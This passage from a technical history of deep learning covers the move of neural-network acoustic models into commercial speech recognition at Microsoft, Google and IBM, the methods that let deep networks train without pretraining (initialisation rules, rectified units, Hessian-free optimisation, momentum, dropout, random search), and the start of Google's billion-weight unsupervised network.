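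In later tests on TIMIT, researchers also changed the network's input. For decades, speech engineers had converted the energy in each frequency band into less correlated numbers that suited Gaussian mixtures. Networks did not need this step, and when the Toronto researchers left it out, the lowest phone error rate fell by 1.7 percentage points, to 20.7%.

### From single sounds to conversation

Good results on TIMIT often fail to carry over to large vocabularies and noisy recordings. In 2010 Microsoft began working with Mohamed and Dahl on a harder test, and Dahl started an internship in Redmond that June. The data consisted of 24 hours of spoken queries from Bing's mobile search, with background music, other voices, accents and hesitations.

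The first attempt simply transferred the TIMIT design, in which each output stood for part of a phone regardless of its neighbours. It got 37.3% of the queries wrong, between the 39.6% of ordinary mixtures and the 36.2% of discriminatively trained ones. (These figures count a query as wrong if it contains any mistake.)

The solution was to use the same states as good mixture systems. A "t" sounds different in "tea" and "tree", so these systems modelled triphones, meaning each phone together with the ones before and after it. About 40 phones give 64,000 possible triphones, far too many to learn separately, so a decision tree grouped the parts that sounded alike. The voice-search system had 761 groups. When the network predicted these groups directly, its error rate fell to about 30%.

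Deng recalls that Microsoft first chose these outputs to protect its large investment in decoder software, which already worked with them. They also turned out to improve accuracy. A label that names one of 9,304 states can provide about 13 bits of information per frame, compared with at most about 7 for one of 150, so the network could learn more from each label. In Microsoft Research's *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search*, Yu remembers being too excited to sleep on the night of the result and telephoning a colleague at the company's Asian laboratory.

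Few others paid attention. The data belonged to Microsoft, so outsiders could not repeat the test, and even the extended training set had only 48 hours of speech. Many speech researchers also remembered that neural network hybrids had performed worse than Gaussian mixture models in the 1990s.

Results on Switchboard, a public benchmark of recorded telephone conversations, changed their minds. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) trained a network with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units on 309 hours of calls. Its word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words divided by words spoken) was 18.5%, compared with 27.4% for discriminatively trained mixtures. On four other transcription tasks that matched the training data less closely, errors fell by 22 to 28%.

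Hinton and colleagues' review sets out the steps between the two systems:

| Acoustic model | Parameters (millions) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 29.4 | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 43.6 | 29.4% |
| Same, with five frames added on each side | 45.1 | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers | 45.1 | 19.6% |
| Same, trained on improved frame labels | 45.1 | 18.6% |
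| Same, with two-thirds of the weights removed | 15.2 | 18.5% |

The one-layer network that saw a single frame did worse than the mixtures, even though it predicted the same 9,304 states and had more parameters. Adding neighbouring frames improved the result by 3.7 percentage points. The largest gain, 6.1 points, came from arranging the same number of weights in seven hidden layers instead of one, so size alone cannot explain it. Pretraining added less than one point.

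Students also took the method to other companies. Mohamed interned at IBM, and Navdeep Jaitly, another of Hinton's students, went to Google in the summer of 2011. Within three months, Jaitly's network had cut errors in Google's voice search by 10%. Vanhoucke estimates that the early experiment that summer would have taken a year on an ordinary processor.

### Large gains and small ones

By 2012 the Toronto group and the three companies had enough results to publish them together in the review. In the table below, "more data" means that the mixtures were trained on more data than the network. The relative reduction is the fall in the error rate divided by the starting rate.

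| Task | Network's training data | Mixtures, same data | Network | Mixtures, more data | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test set | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) | 32% |
| Switchboard, second test set | 309 hours | 23.6% | 16.1% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) | 32% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 hours | – | 12.3% | 16.0% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole queries) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | – | 16% |
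| YouTube | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% | – | 9% |
| English Broadcast News | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | – | 7% |

The network performed better on every task, but its margin varied more than fourfold. Deng attributes the differences he saw at Microsoft to the amount of training data. The network's relative advantage grew with the size of the training set, from TIMIT to voice search to Switchboard. That pattern does not hold across the companies, since YouTube had almost 60 times as much training data as Bing voice search but a smaller gain. At IBM, researchers used a deep network to produce input features for a mixture system. On Broadcast News, this lowered the error rate by 1.3 percentage points with 50 hours of training data and by 0.5 points with 430 hours.

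The strength of the baseline explains more of the variation in gains. On Switchboard, the Gaussian mixture system with the 27.4% error rate made one pass over the recording and did not adapt to the speaker. The mixture systems for YouTube and Broadcast News did adapt, and those two tasks showed the smallest gains. In both cases, the neural network took the adapted features as input, so its input was already corrected for differences between voices.

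Two further results on Switchboard support this explanation. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2012) at Microsoft report that the network's advantage shrank from a third to a quarter once the mixtures also received discriminatively trained features. A deep network that Kingsbury's group at IBM trained on whole utterances had a word error rate of 13.3% on the second test set, against 14.5% for the best mixture system with speaker adaptation and several passes. That is a relative reduction of 8%, about the same as on YouTube and Broadcast News.

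Deep networks seem to have learned much of what speaker adaptation had supplied. Vanhoucke's slides compare several 2013 studies in which researchers added speaker adaptation to networks. Adaptation reduced errors by 10% or 32% in networks with fewer than 10 million parameters, but by only 5 to 7% in networks with 45 to 60 million. The studies used different methods, so the trend is only suggestive.

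Network size and computing time probably mattered too. The YouTube system had 17,552 states, and because such a large output layer required a lot of computation, Google's researchers used only 1,000 units in most of the hidden layers. IBM's network for Broadcast News had 1,024 units per layer, half as many as Microsoft's for Switchboard. No group compared the same network with the same kind of baseline on all the tasks, so the table does not show how much each cause contributed.

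For a company, an 8% reduction in errors over the best system mattered less than how easily it could get that reduction. On Switchboard's first test set, a single pass with a network trained on 309 hours of speech matched a combination of adapted, multi-pass mixture systems trained on 2,000 hours. Google's network, trained on 5,870 hours, also beat a production model trained on far more. But almost half the words in the YouTube transcripts were still wrong, and that many errors could make a product useless.

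### Fast enough for a live service

A voice service has to process speech as fast as people talk. Google's network had about 29 million weights and used nearly all of them for each frame of speech. At 100 frames a second, that required about 2.9 billion multiplications a second. A mixture system of similar size needed much less computation because it scored only the states the decoder needed, on average about 25 to 30% of them. Graphics cards could have done the arithmetic easily, but Google's computing clusters, like most others, ran on ordinary processors.

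In *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs* (late 2011), Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao measured how much of the gap better programming could close. The times below are for the network alone, on a single processor.

| Program | Time to process 1 second of speech |
|---|---|
| Straightforward version | 3.89 s |
| Optimised, four multiplications at a time | 1.36 s |
| 8-bit numbers, without special instructions | 1.52 s |
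| 8-bit numbers, with special instructions | 0.47 s |
| Same, several frames at a time | 0.36 s |
| Same, computing only the outputs needed | 0.21 s |

Programs normally store a weight in 32 bits. Vanhoucke and colleagues scaled the weights in each layer by the largest one and rounded them to whole numbers between −128 and 127, which fit into 8 bits. Rounding does little harm here because the logistic curve limits how far errors can grow. The smaller numbers cut memory use to between a quarter and a third of what it had been. The 8-bit program beat the best 32-bit one only with a newer processor instruction that multiplies sixteen 8-bit weights by sixteen inputs in one step.

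In the last row, the program computes an output only when the decoder needs it, because the output layer holds 55% of the weights. A state that the decoder needs for one frame is usually needed for the next, so the program computes that state's output for several frames while its weights are loaded.

Hinton and colleagues summarise the improvement as a cut from 1.6 seconds to 210 milliseconds. Compared with the straightforward program, the speed-up was more than 18-fold. A complete recogniser gains less, because the decoder takes time too. In a test on 27,400 spoken queries and messages, the 32-bit system processed nine out of ten within 2.91 times their duration. With 8-bit weights, that limit fell to 0.90 times, just fast enough for live use, and the word error rate went from 14.9% to 14.8%.

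Training remained slow. Microsoft split a network across four graphics cards, which made training 3.3 times as fast. Google spread training over clusters of ordinary processors with a system called DistBelief.

### Products and a stage in Tianjin

Microsoft and Google each claimed to have been first to market. In *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, Rob Knies announced that Microsoft was adding the Switchboard method to its Audio Video Indexing Service, which lets customers search for words spoken in recordings. Microsoft Research called this the first commercial release of speech recognition based on a deep network. The news was public by 22 June 2012, when the user sparknlaunch (2012) posted *Microsoft Research make breakthrough in audio speech recognition* on the programmers' forum Hacker News.

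Google's version arrived that summer with Jelly Bean, a new release of Android. In *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, published on 6 August, Vanhoucke (2012) told users that anyone speaking to an Android phone was probably talking to a neural network, and reported that errors had fallen by more than 20%. His slides describe the system as the first "user-facing" one of its kind. This may not conflict with Microsoft's claim, since Microsoft sold its service to organisations with archives to search, while Google's was available to anyone with a new enough phone.

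Android sent the sound to the network on Google's servers, where eight computers shared the work, according to PhoneArena's *The secret of Google's amazing voice recognition revealed*, which quotes an article in Wired. By June 2013 Google's researchers also had a recogniser of about 40 megabytes, including a 4-megabyte network, that could take dictation in real time on a phone from 2011.

The press reported an improvement of about 25% for Android users, close to the 23% that Google had measured on Voice Input. Vanhoucke said of replacing one component, "It kind of came as a surprise that we could do so much better" (ETCentric, *Google Improves Voice Recognition with Neural Algorithms*, 2013).

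Microsoft gave the method its most public showing on 25 October 2012, at a conference in Tianjin, China. Rick Rashid, the head of its research division, spoke in English while software transcribed his words, translated them into Chinese and read the translation aloud in a synthetic voice modelled on his own. The deep network did the transcription, and any word it misheard would be translated as if it were correct. Yu (2012) included the event in his keynote at a workshop on spoken-language translation that December. A single talk by one speaker is much weaker evidence than the Switchboard results, but it let people outside the field see what the method was for.

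Accuracy kept improving. In *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) reported over 40% fewer errors on Switchboard than with conventional mixture models, and called this arguably the largest gain speech recognition had ever had from a single technology. In 2016, Microsoft reported a word error rate of 5.9% on conversational speech, about the same as professional transcribers achieved on the same recordings (MacRumors, *Microsoft Hails 'Historic Achievement' in Speech Recognition Technology*, 2016).

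In 2015 Deng listed Apple's Siri, Microsoft's Cortana, Google Now and the voice services of Baidu, iFlytek and Nuance among the products that used deep learning. The changeover was gradual even at Google. Beaufays (2015) writes in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* that the company's voicemail transcription had relied on Gaussian mixtures since its launch in 2009. Google announced a recurrent network to replace them only in 2015, three years after Jelly Bean.

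## How deep networks came to be trained without pretraining

The speech networks that Toronto students took to Microsoft, IBM and Google relied on layer-by-layer pretraining, introduced in 2006. The Lugano group had trained deep digit networks without it, but their success did not explain why earlier attempts had failed. Between 2010 and 2013, researchers in Montreal and Toronto found several causes of those failures and ways to avoid them. By 2013, a group with plenty of labelled speech could skip pretraining with almost no loss in performance.

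### How an error signal shrinks or grows

In backpropagation, each hidden unit adds up the error signals of the units it feeds, weighted by its connections to them, and multiplies the total by the slope of its activation function. Early in training the weights are random, so the terms in the sum have mixed signs and largely cancel. If a unit feeds n others and the n terms are independent and average zero, the variance of their sum (its average squared size) is n times the variance of one term. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the error signal by n × Var(w) × slope², where Var(w) is the variance of the initial weights.

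Before 2010, a common rule was to draw each weight uniformly at random from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the layer below. A uniform distribution between −a and a has a variance of a²/3, so the variance of the weights, Var(w), is 1/(3n), and n × Var(w) is 1/3 for any n. Many networks used the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Its slope at zero is 1, so it leaves small signals almost unchanged, and each layer multiplies their variance by about n × Var(w). The variance therefore falls to about a third at each layer, and the signal's typical size to about √(1/3), or 0.58, of what it was.

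These factors multiply from layer to layer:

| Units and range of initial weights | 1 layer | 5 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, ±1/√n | × 0.58 | × 1/16 | × 1/243 |
| Tanh, ±1.73/√n | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Tanh, ±3/√n | × 1.73 | × 16 | × 243 |
| Logistic, ±1/√n | × 0.14 | × 1/16,000 | × 1/255,000,000 |

The logistic curve does worst because its slope is never more than 0.25. The figures hold only at the start of training and while the units stay on the steep middle part of their curves. Weights as large as ±3/√n would push many tanh units onto the flat ends, where the gradient would vanish because the slope is close to zero. Fleuret's lecture slides *Parameter initialization* give the same two causes of vanishing gradients, badly scaled weights and units on the flat part of the curve.

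The variance calculation comes from *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010). Glorot and Bengio also measured what happened inside networks as they trained. To their surprise, the slopes for the weights were about the same size in every layer, even though the error signals got smaller toward the input. The slope for a weight is the error signal above it times the activity below it. Under the old rule, activity shrinks on the way up and the error signal shrinks on the way down, so the two effects roughly cancel. Extra depth therefore makes the slopes smaller in every layer at first, not just the bottom ones, and they come to differ between layers only later in training.

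A further problem with logistic units was that, in a network with four hidden layers, the outputs of the top hidden layer soon fell to nearly zero and began to recover only after about 100 rounds of training. With five hidden layers, they never recovered. Glorot and Bengio suggest that the features reaching the top of an untrained network are useless for the task, so training first reduces their influence by pushing them toward zero. This does no harm to a tanh unit, whose curve is steepest at zero, but a logistic unit with an output near zero learns very little because its curve is flat there.

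### A rule for the initial weights

The remedy follows from the same formula. On the way up, a unit adds up n_in inputs, so activity keeps its variance if n_in × Var(w) = 1. On the way down, a unit collects error signals from n_out units, so they keep their variance if n_out × Var(w) = 1. Both conditions can hold only when the two layers are the same size. Glorot and Bengio compromised on

Var(w) = 2/(n_in + n_out).

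Setting this equal to a²/3 gives the range from which to draw the weights, ±√(6/(n_in + n_out)).

In the first layer of a digit network, with 784 pixels below and 1,000 units above, the rule gives the weights a range of ±0.058 and a variance of 0.00112. The variance of the activity going up is multiplied by 784 × 0.00112 = 0.88, and that of the signal going down by 1,000 × 0.00112 = 1.12. Both factors are close to the target of 1, one slightly below it and the other slightly above. The old rule would have used a range of ±0.036, with factors of 0.33 and 0.43.

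Glorot and Bengio tested the rule by training networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units on four image datasets. One was an unlimited set of computer-generated pictures, each containing one or two shapes drawn from triangles, parallelograms and ellipses. The photographs in the table's last column were greyscale, 37 pixels wide and divided into ten classes.

| Units | Initial weights | Drawn shapes | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | Small photographs |
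|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Old rule | 82.6% | 2.21% | 57.3% | 70.7% |
| Tanh | Old rule | 27.2% | 1.76% | 55.9% | 70.6% |
| Tanh | New rule | 15.6% | 1.64% | 52.9% | 68.6% |

Guessing among the nine classes of drawn shapes would give an error rate of about 89%, so the logistic network had learned very little. The new rule cut the tanh network's error on these shapes by more than 40%. The gains on real images were much smaller, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. Fully connected networks were a poor choice for photographs, and DanNet's error on CIFAR-10 a year later was under 20%. Glorot and Bengio concluded that keeping signals at a constant size removed a good part of the gap between pretrained networks and purely supervised ones.

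### Rectified linear units

Changing the curve can also protect the signal. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes y = max(0, x). It passes a positive total on unchanged, so its slope there is 1, and outputs zero for a negative total, where its slope is 0. The slope is undefined at zero, so programs use one of these two values.

An active rectified linear unit has a slope of 1, so its slope doesn't shrink the error signal passing back through it, however many layers the network has. Inactive units block the signal completely, but each example activates a different set of units, so most units receive the signal on some examples. The function also takes little computation because it needs no exponential.

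Kevin Jarrett, Yann LeCun and colleagues at New York University tested rectification in object recognition systems in 2009, and Vinod Nair and Hinton built rectified units into restricted Boltzmann machines in 2010. Neither group was trying to eliminate pretraining. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Glorot, Bordes and Bengio found that on tasks with large labelled datasets, their rectified networks could reach their best performance without pretraining. Extra unlabelled data could still help when labels were scarce.

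Rectified units need carefully chosen initial weights and biases. With random weights, about half of the units are inactive for any given example, so under the 2010 rule the variance of the error signal would halve at each layer. A unit whose total input is negative for every example never learns, because its slope is always zero. In an appendix to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), Hinton's group describes trying different variances for the initial weights until one worked, which usually took only a few attempts, and setting the hidden units' biases to 1 so that most units began active.

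Speech researchers soon adopted the new units. Deng and colleagues wrote in 2013 that networks learn much faster with them but also overfit faster. Maas, Qi and colleagues noted in *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) that several groups had found the units lowered word error rates and simplified training.

### Steps that take account of curvature

James Martens, a student in Toronto, blamed gradient descent, which is slow when the loss is shaped like a long narrow valley, steep across and nearly level along the bottom. The loss ½(100x² + y²) is a simple example. Starting from x = 1 and y = 1, the slope is 100 across the valley and only 1 along it. With a learning rate above 0.02, each step across the valley overshoots by more than the last. At a safe rate of 0.01, y shrinks by 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting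 value. Someone watching the loss fall this slowly could easily conclude that training was stuck.

Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, thought that researchers training deep networks had mistaken such valleys for bad local minima.

Newton's method avoids the problem by dividing the slope in each direction by the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. In the example, the slopes are 100 and 1 and the curvatures are the same, so the method moves by 1 in each direction and reaches the bottom in one step. Dividing by the curvature also helps with vanishing gradients. Where slopes shrink on the way down through the layers, the curvature shrinks similarly, so the division restores a reasonable step.

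The obstacle is size. The curvatures for every pair of weights form a table called the Hessian. For Hinton's 2006 digit network, with 1.7 million weights, it would have almost three trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation never computes the table. It relies on two facts: the product of the Hessian and any direction d is the change in the slopes after a tiny move along d, and an old procedure called conjugate gradient can find a good step from such products alone. One round goes as follows:

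1. Compute the slopes from the whole training set.
2. Approximate the loss near the current weights by a quadratic bowl with those slopes and the local curvature. A smaller sample of the examples is enough for the curvature.
3. Use conjugate gradient to move toward the bottom of the bowl, starting from the step found in the previous round. Stop when progress becomes slow.
4. Take the step and compare the fall in the loss with the fall that the bowl predicted. If it is less than a quarter of the prediction, increase a damping term by half, which makes later steps more cautious. If it is more than three-quarters, reduce the damping by a third.

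Optimisation specialists had used the idea for decades, but Martens found that off-the-shelf versions did not work on neural networks. He adjusted the damping in this way and replaced the Hessian with the related Gauss-Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature. Reusing the previous step made the method about ten times better. A run rarely needed more than 200 rounds, though each could involve hundreds of passes over the sample.

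He also chose the initial weights in his own way, giving each unit only 15 incoming connections with nonzero weights. The weights could then be large enough to make the units differ from each other without pushing any unit's output onto the flat ends of the curve.

The test used a set of deep autoencoders from 2006, which compress an image into a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. One reduced pictures of curves from 784 pixels to six numbers. The table gives the squared reconstruction error. The digit networks were trained with a penalty on large weights.

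| Training method | Curves, training set | Curves, new images | Digits, training set | Digits, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then the 2006 fine-tuning | 0.74 | 0.82 | 2.07 | 2.61 |
| Random weights, then Hessian-free | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Pretraining, then Hessian-free | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.60 | 2.28 |

On the curves, a random start with the new optimiser beat pretraining by a wide margin, and adding pretraining to the new optimiser made almost no difference. On the digits, pretraining still lowered the error on new images from 2.55 to 2.28. Martens took this to mean that his method had nearly solved the problem of fitting the training set, and that pretraining still helped somewhat to reduce overfitting.

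### Momentum nearly catches up

Hessian-free optimisation was complicated, and three years later it turned out that most of the benefit was available from a method dating from 1964. With momentum, training keeps a running step v and updates it together with the weights w:

v ← μv − εg, then w ← w + v.

Here g is the slope, ε is the learning rate, and μ is the share of the previous step that carries over. On a steady slope, the steps grow to 1/(1 − μ) times their size without momentum, which is ten times for μ = 0.9 and a hundred times for μ = 0.99. Across a valley, successive slopes point in opposite directions and mostly cancel. In the valley above, where one curvature is 100 times the other, well-chosen momentum should in theory reduce the number of steps by a factor of about √100, or ten.

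Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, trained the same autoencoders from Martens's sparse initial weights. They started μ at 0.5 and raised it gradually, to 0.9 after 1,000 updates and 0.99 after about 12,000, stopping at a chosen maximum. They also tried a variant by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, which measures the slope at w + μv, the point to which momentum is about to carry the weights, and so corrects a bad running step one update earlier.

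The errors below are squared errors on the training set, with the best maximum for μ in each case.

| Method | Curves | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 0.48 | 2.1 | 36.4 |
| Ordinary momentum | 0.10 | 0.77 | 8.3 |
| Nesterov's variant | 0.074 | 0.73 | 7.7 |
| Hessian-free, 2010 | 0.11 | 1.40 | 12.0 |
| Hessian-free, improved | 0.058 | 0.69 | 7.5 |

Momentum beat the 2010 results on all three tasks, but the comparison favors momentum because the earlier runs used a penalty on large weights. The improved Hessian-free runs dropped the penalty toward the end and did slightly better than momentum. Part of the momentum result came from lowering μ to 0.9 for the last 1,000 of 750,000 updates, which let the weights settle. On faces, this alone reduced the error from 10.8 to 7.7.

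Researchers had studied momentum for decades without noticing that it could do this. Sutskever and colleagues offer two reasons. First, theorists had concentrated on the final stage of training, when noise from the small batches outweighs any advantage, but deep networks spend most of their time in the earlier stage of steady progress. Second, experimenters had started from initial weights so bad that momentum could not make up for them. Good initial weights were not sufficient either, as the first row of the table shows, but they helped a great deal. In 2011, Olivier Chapelle and Dumitru Erhan had already beaten the 2006 autoencoder results with plain stochastic gradient descent and the initial weights of Glorot and Bengio.

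### Dropout

Better optimisation makes a network fit its training examples more closely, which can worsen overfitting. The Lugano group had dealt with overfitting by distorting its training images and averaging the outputs of up to 35 networks. In July 2012, Hinton's group introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. Dropout gives a single network some of the benefit of averaging many.

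1. For each training example, switch off every hidden unit with a probability of one half. In some experiments, also switch off each input with a probability of 20%.
2. Run the example through the units that remain, backpropagate the error through them, and update their weights.
3. If the weights coming into a unit have grown beyond a fixed total size, scale them down. With this limit in place, training can start with a very high learning rate.
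4. Draw a new random selection for the next example.
5. At test time, keep every unit switched on and halve the weights that lead out of the hidden units.

Halving the weights keeps the next layer's total input at its average level in training. Suppose four units each output 1 when on and feed a unit above through weights of 0.5. In training, two of them are on at a time on average, so the unit above receives an average total of 1. With all four on, it would receive 2, and halving the weights to 0.25 brings this back to 1.

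The "co-adaptation" in the title refers to features that are useful only in combination with specific other features. Such combinations can fit accidental patterns in the training set very precisely. Because dropout may remove any of the other units during training, each unit has to learn a feature that is useful with many different combinations of them. Dropout also resembles training a very large ensemble of networks. A network with 1,000 hidden units contains 2^1000 smaller networks, all sharing weights, and each update trains one of them. For a single hidden layer with a softmax output, the full network with its hidden units' outgoing weights halved gives exactly the normalised geometric mean of all the smaller networks' predictions. With more layers, this is only an approximation.

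The paper covers speech, text and images:

| Task | Error without dropout | Error with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, short slices of speech | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Reuters, news stories by topic | 31.05% | 29.62% |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 48.6% | 42.4% |

The ImageNet figures overstate dropout's own effect, because the network trained without it also had two fewer layers. On MNIST, Hinton's group reported that the best published result for a standard network, without pretraining or distorted images, was 160 errors on the 10,000 test images. Dropout in the hidden layers reduced this to about 130, and dropping input pixels as well reduced it to about 110. A pretrained belief net with ordinary fine-tuning made 118 errors, so a network without pretraining now did slightly better.

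Dropout worked well with rectified units because it controlled the overfitting that came with their faster learning. The winner of the ImageNet contest that autumn used both.

### Choosing the settings at random

All these methods required choosing settings such as the learning rate, the maximum momentum, and the number and width of the layers. Deng and colleagues called this a major barrier to using deep networks. Finding good values took considerable skill, the best value of one setting could depend on another, and every trial meant training a network.

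Researchers commonly used a grid, picking a few values for each setting and training every combination. One grid in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) has three layer widths, five learning rates, four weight penalties, five pretraining rates, four levels of added noise and a yes-or-no choice about sharing weights. This gives 2,400 combinations for each depth, before any repetition with different random starts.

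In 2012, James Bergstra and Bengio argued for choosing combinations of settings at random instead of from a grid. Suppose a researcher can run nine trials with two settings, and only the learning rate makes much difference. A three-by-three grid tests three learning rates, each three times, while nine random draws test nine. A grid wastes more trials when there are more settings that hardly matter, and nobody knows in advance which ones those are. The number of random trials needed also does not grow with the number of settings. If 5% of all combinations are good enough, 60 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). In Bergstra and Bengio's experiments, random search found neural networks as good as those from a grid, or better, in a small fraction of the computing time.

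Random search made comparisons between training methods fairer too, since a method could look bad merely because nobody had found its best learning rate.

### What had pretraining been doing?

Pretraining might have helped for at least three reasons. It could have given the weights a suitable scale, started them at a point from which gradient descent reached a lower loss, or acted as a regulariser, making the network more likely to find solutions that work on new examples. Erhan and colleagues used months of computing time on a cluster to try to distinguish between these explanations.

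Experiments on MNIST first confirmed that pretraining helped. They used up to 400 random starts for each network design. Pretrained networks improved steadily as hidden layers were added, from one to four. Without pretraining, error rose beyond two layers, and networks with five could not be trained.

To test whether pretraining helped by giving the weights a better scale, researchers pretrained a network, recorded the distribution of weights in each layer, and drew new random weights from the same distributions. The new weights had the same scale as the pretrained ones but none of the learned patterns. With two hidden layers, the error was 1.77% with the usual random start, 1.69% with the redrawn weights, and 1.37% with pretraining, so scale accounted for little of the gain.

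Other results suggested that pretraining acts as a form of regularisation. In networks with two or three hidden layers, pretraining did not generally lower the training loss, but at any given training loss the pretrained networks did better on new digits. Pretraining also hurt networks with small layers, as expected if it restricts a network that already has little capacity. Ordinary weight penalties gave far less benefit.

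The last experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that pretraining is a normal regulariser. The benefit of a normal regulariser should fade as data grow, so Erhan and colleagues generated 10 million distorted digits. The advantage of pretraining did not fade, and the pretrained network now had a lower error even on its training examples. The researchers proposed that the earliest examples move a network into a region of possible weights that later training cannot leave, and that pretraining leads to a better region.

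Speech researchers, who had far more labelled data than MNIST provides, found less need for pretraining. Hinton and colleagues reported in 2012 that pretraining improved results on Switchboard by less than one percentage point, and by even less in networks with five or more hidden layers. The benefit on MNIST, by contrast, had grown with depth. Even a network with two hidden layers and no pretraining outperformed the best discriminatively trained mixture models on Switchboard.

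On Microsoft's voice-search data, adding labelled speech improved accuracy more than adding unlabelled speech. Starting from 24 hours of recordings, researchers doubled the amount used for pretraining, and the share of queries transcribed correctly rose from 69.6% to 69.8%. When the extra recordings were labelled, it rose to 71.7%.

In 2013, Deng and colleagues, including Hinton, wrote that with a lot of labelled data, pretraining mainly gave the initial weights about the right scale, and that there were simpler ways to do that. In 2014, Maas and colleagues reported that random initial weights and pretraining led to nearly identical final performance in speech recognition.

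The experiment with redrawn weights, which this seems to contradict, used MNIST, with 50,000 training images, and only one or two hidden layers, so it is weak evidence about a network with seven layers and 309 hours of speech. The 10 million digits are a more serious objection, but Erhan and colleagues compared pretraining only with the old rule for initial weights, which Glorot and Bengio were showing to be a poor one. Nobody had yet compared pretraining against well-scaled weights and tuned momentum on a very large labelled set of images. The speech results are the better guide for large labelled datasets, since they came from real tasks and several laboratories agreed on them.

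Pretraining still helped when there were fewer labels. On TIMIT, a much smaller speech collection than Switchboard, it reduced the phone error rate of a six-layer network from 23.4% to 22.4%. On MNIST, dropout without pretraining gave about 110 errors. Adding dropout to a pretrained belief net cut its errors from 118 to 92, and a related pretrained model with dropout averaged 79. Hinton and colleagues expected pretraining to be far more helpful for languages with little transcribed speech. Unlabelled photographs were still much easier to collect than labelled ones, and in 2012 Google's researchers measured a gain on ImageNet from pretraining, using a network trained on 16,000 processor cores.

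## Google's 16,000-core network and its cheaper successor

Google's work on very large networks began in 2011 at Google X, the company laboratory that was also developing self-driving cars. Andrew Ng and Jeff Dean led the project. Ng's Stanford group had trained a network of 96 million weights on a graphics card in 2009, and Dean was a Google engineer who specialised in spreading one job over thousands of computers. Their team became known as Google Brain.

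Dean had tried something similar for his undergraduate thesis in 1990, when he trained neural networks on a machine with 32 processors. He expected that to be enough for impressive results. In Patel's 2025 interview *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, he recalled that networks turned out to need about a million times more computing power before they worked on real problems. By about 2010 computers were fast enough. The team used the ordinary processors in Google's data centres.

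The first large experiment was an attempt to learn a face detector from unlabelled pictures. Until then, unsupervised methods had mostly found edges and blobs. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) suspected that this was partly because researchers had shrunk their images and networks to keep training times practical.

### Ten million video frames

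Le and colleagues took one colour frame, 200 by 200 pixels, from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Most earlier work of this kind had used images 32 pixels wide. To estimate how common faces were, they ran a standard face detector on 100,000 random patches from the frames, and it found faces in fewer than 3% of the patches.

The network was an autoencoder with nine layers, in three stages that each repeated the same three steps:

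1. **Filtering.** Each unit multiplies the values in a patch of 18 by 18 pixels by its weights and adds up the products.
2. **Pooling.** Each unit takes a 5-by-5 block of neighbouring filter outputs and computes the square root of the sum of their squares. If an edge shifts slightly, so that one filter's output falls from 1 to 0 and its neighbour's rises from 0 to 1, the pooled value stays at 1.
3. **Contrast normalisation.** Each unit subtracts the average of its neighbours from its input and divides by their typical size, which makes dim and bright parts of an image comparable.

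Training changed only the filters' weights. Unlike the filters in LeNet-5 or DanNet, these did not share weights across positions, which accounts for most of the network's size. An 18-by-18-pixel window, moved one pixel at a time, fits into the image in 183 × 183 = 33,489 places. With eight filters at each place and 972 weights per filter (18 × 18 pixels in three colours), the first stage alone had about 260 million weights. A convolutional layer with the same eight filters would have fewer than 8,000. Le and colleagues chose separate weights because they wanted the network to learn to ignore other changes besides shifts in position.

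The whole network had just over a billion weights. Google's researchers have variously described it as 30, 50 or 100 times larger than earlier networks. It was about 12 times larger than the Stanford network of 2009.

For an input x, each stage tried to minimise

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²).

W₁ holds the filter weights, and W₂ holds the weights that turn the filter outputs back into an image, so the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second term, Hⱼ holds the fixed weights of pooling unit j, ε is a small constant, and λ, which was 0.1, sets how much the term counts. This term is the sum of all the pooled values, so it is small when only a few pooling units are active.

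It also affects which filters end up in the same pool. Suppose two filters output 3 and 4 for an image. If they feed the same pooling unit, they add √(3² + 4²) = 5 to the sum, but if they feed different units, they add 3 + 4 = 7. Training thus favours pools of filters that respond to the same images, such as filters for one edge at slightly different angles, even though the formula contains no labels. A pooling unit then responds to the edge at any of those angles.

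### Splitting one network over 169 machines

A billion weights take up four gigabytes, and training also needs memory for their gradients. Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012), in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, note that graphics cards usually had less than six gigabytes of memory and lost most of their speed advantage when a network did not fit. They instead used DistBelief, Google's cluster software, which combined two kinds of parallelism.

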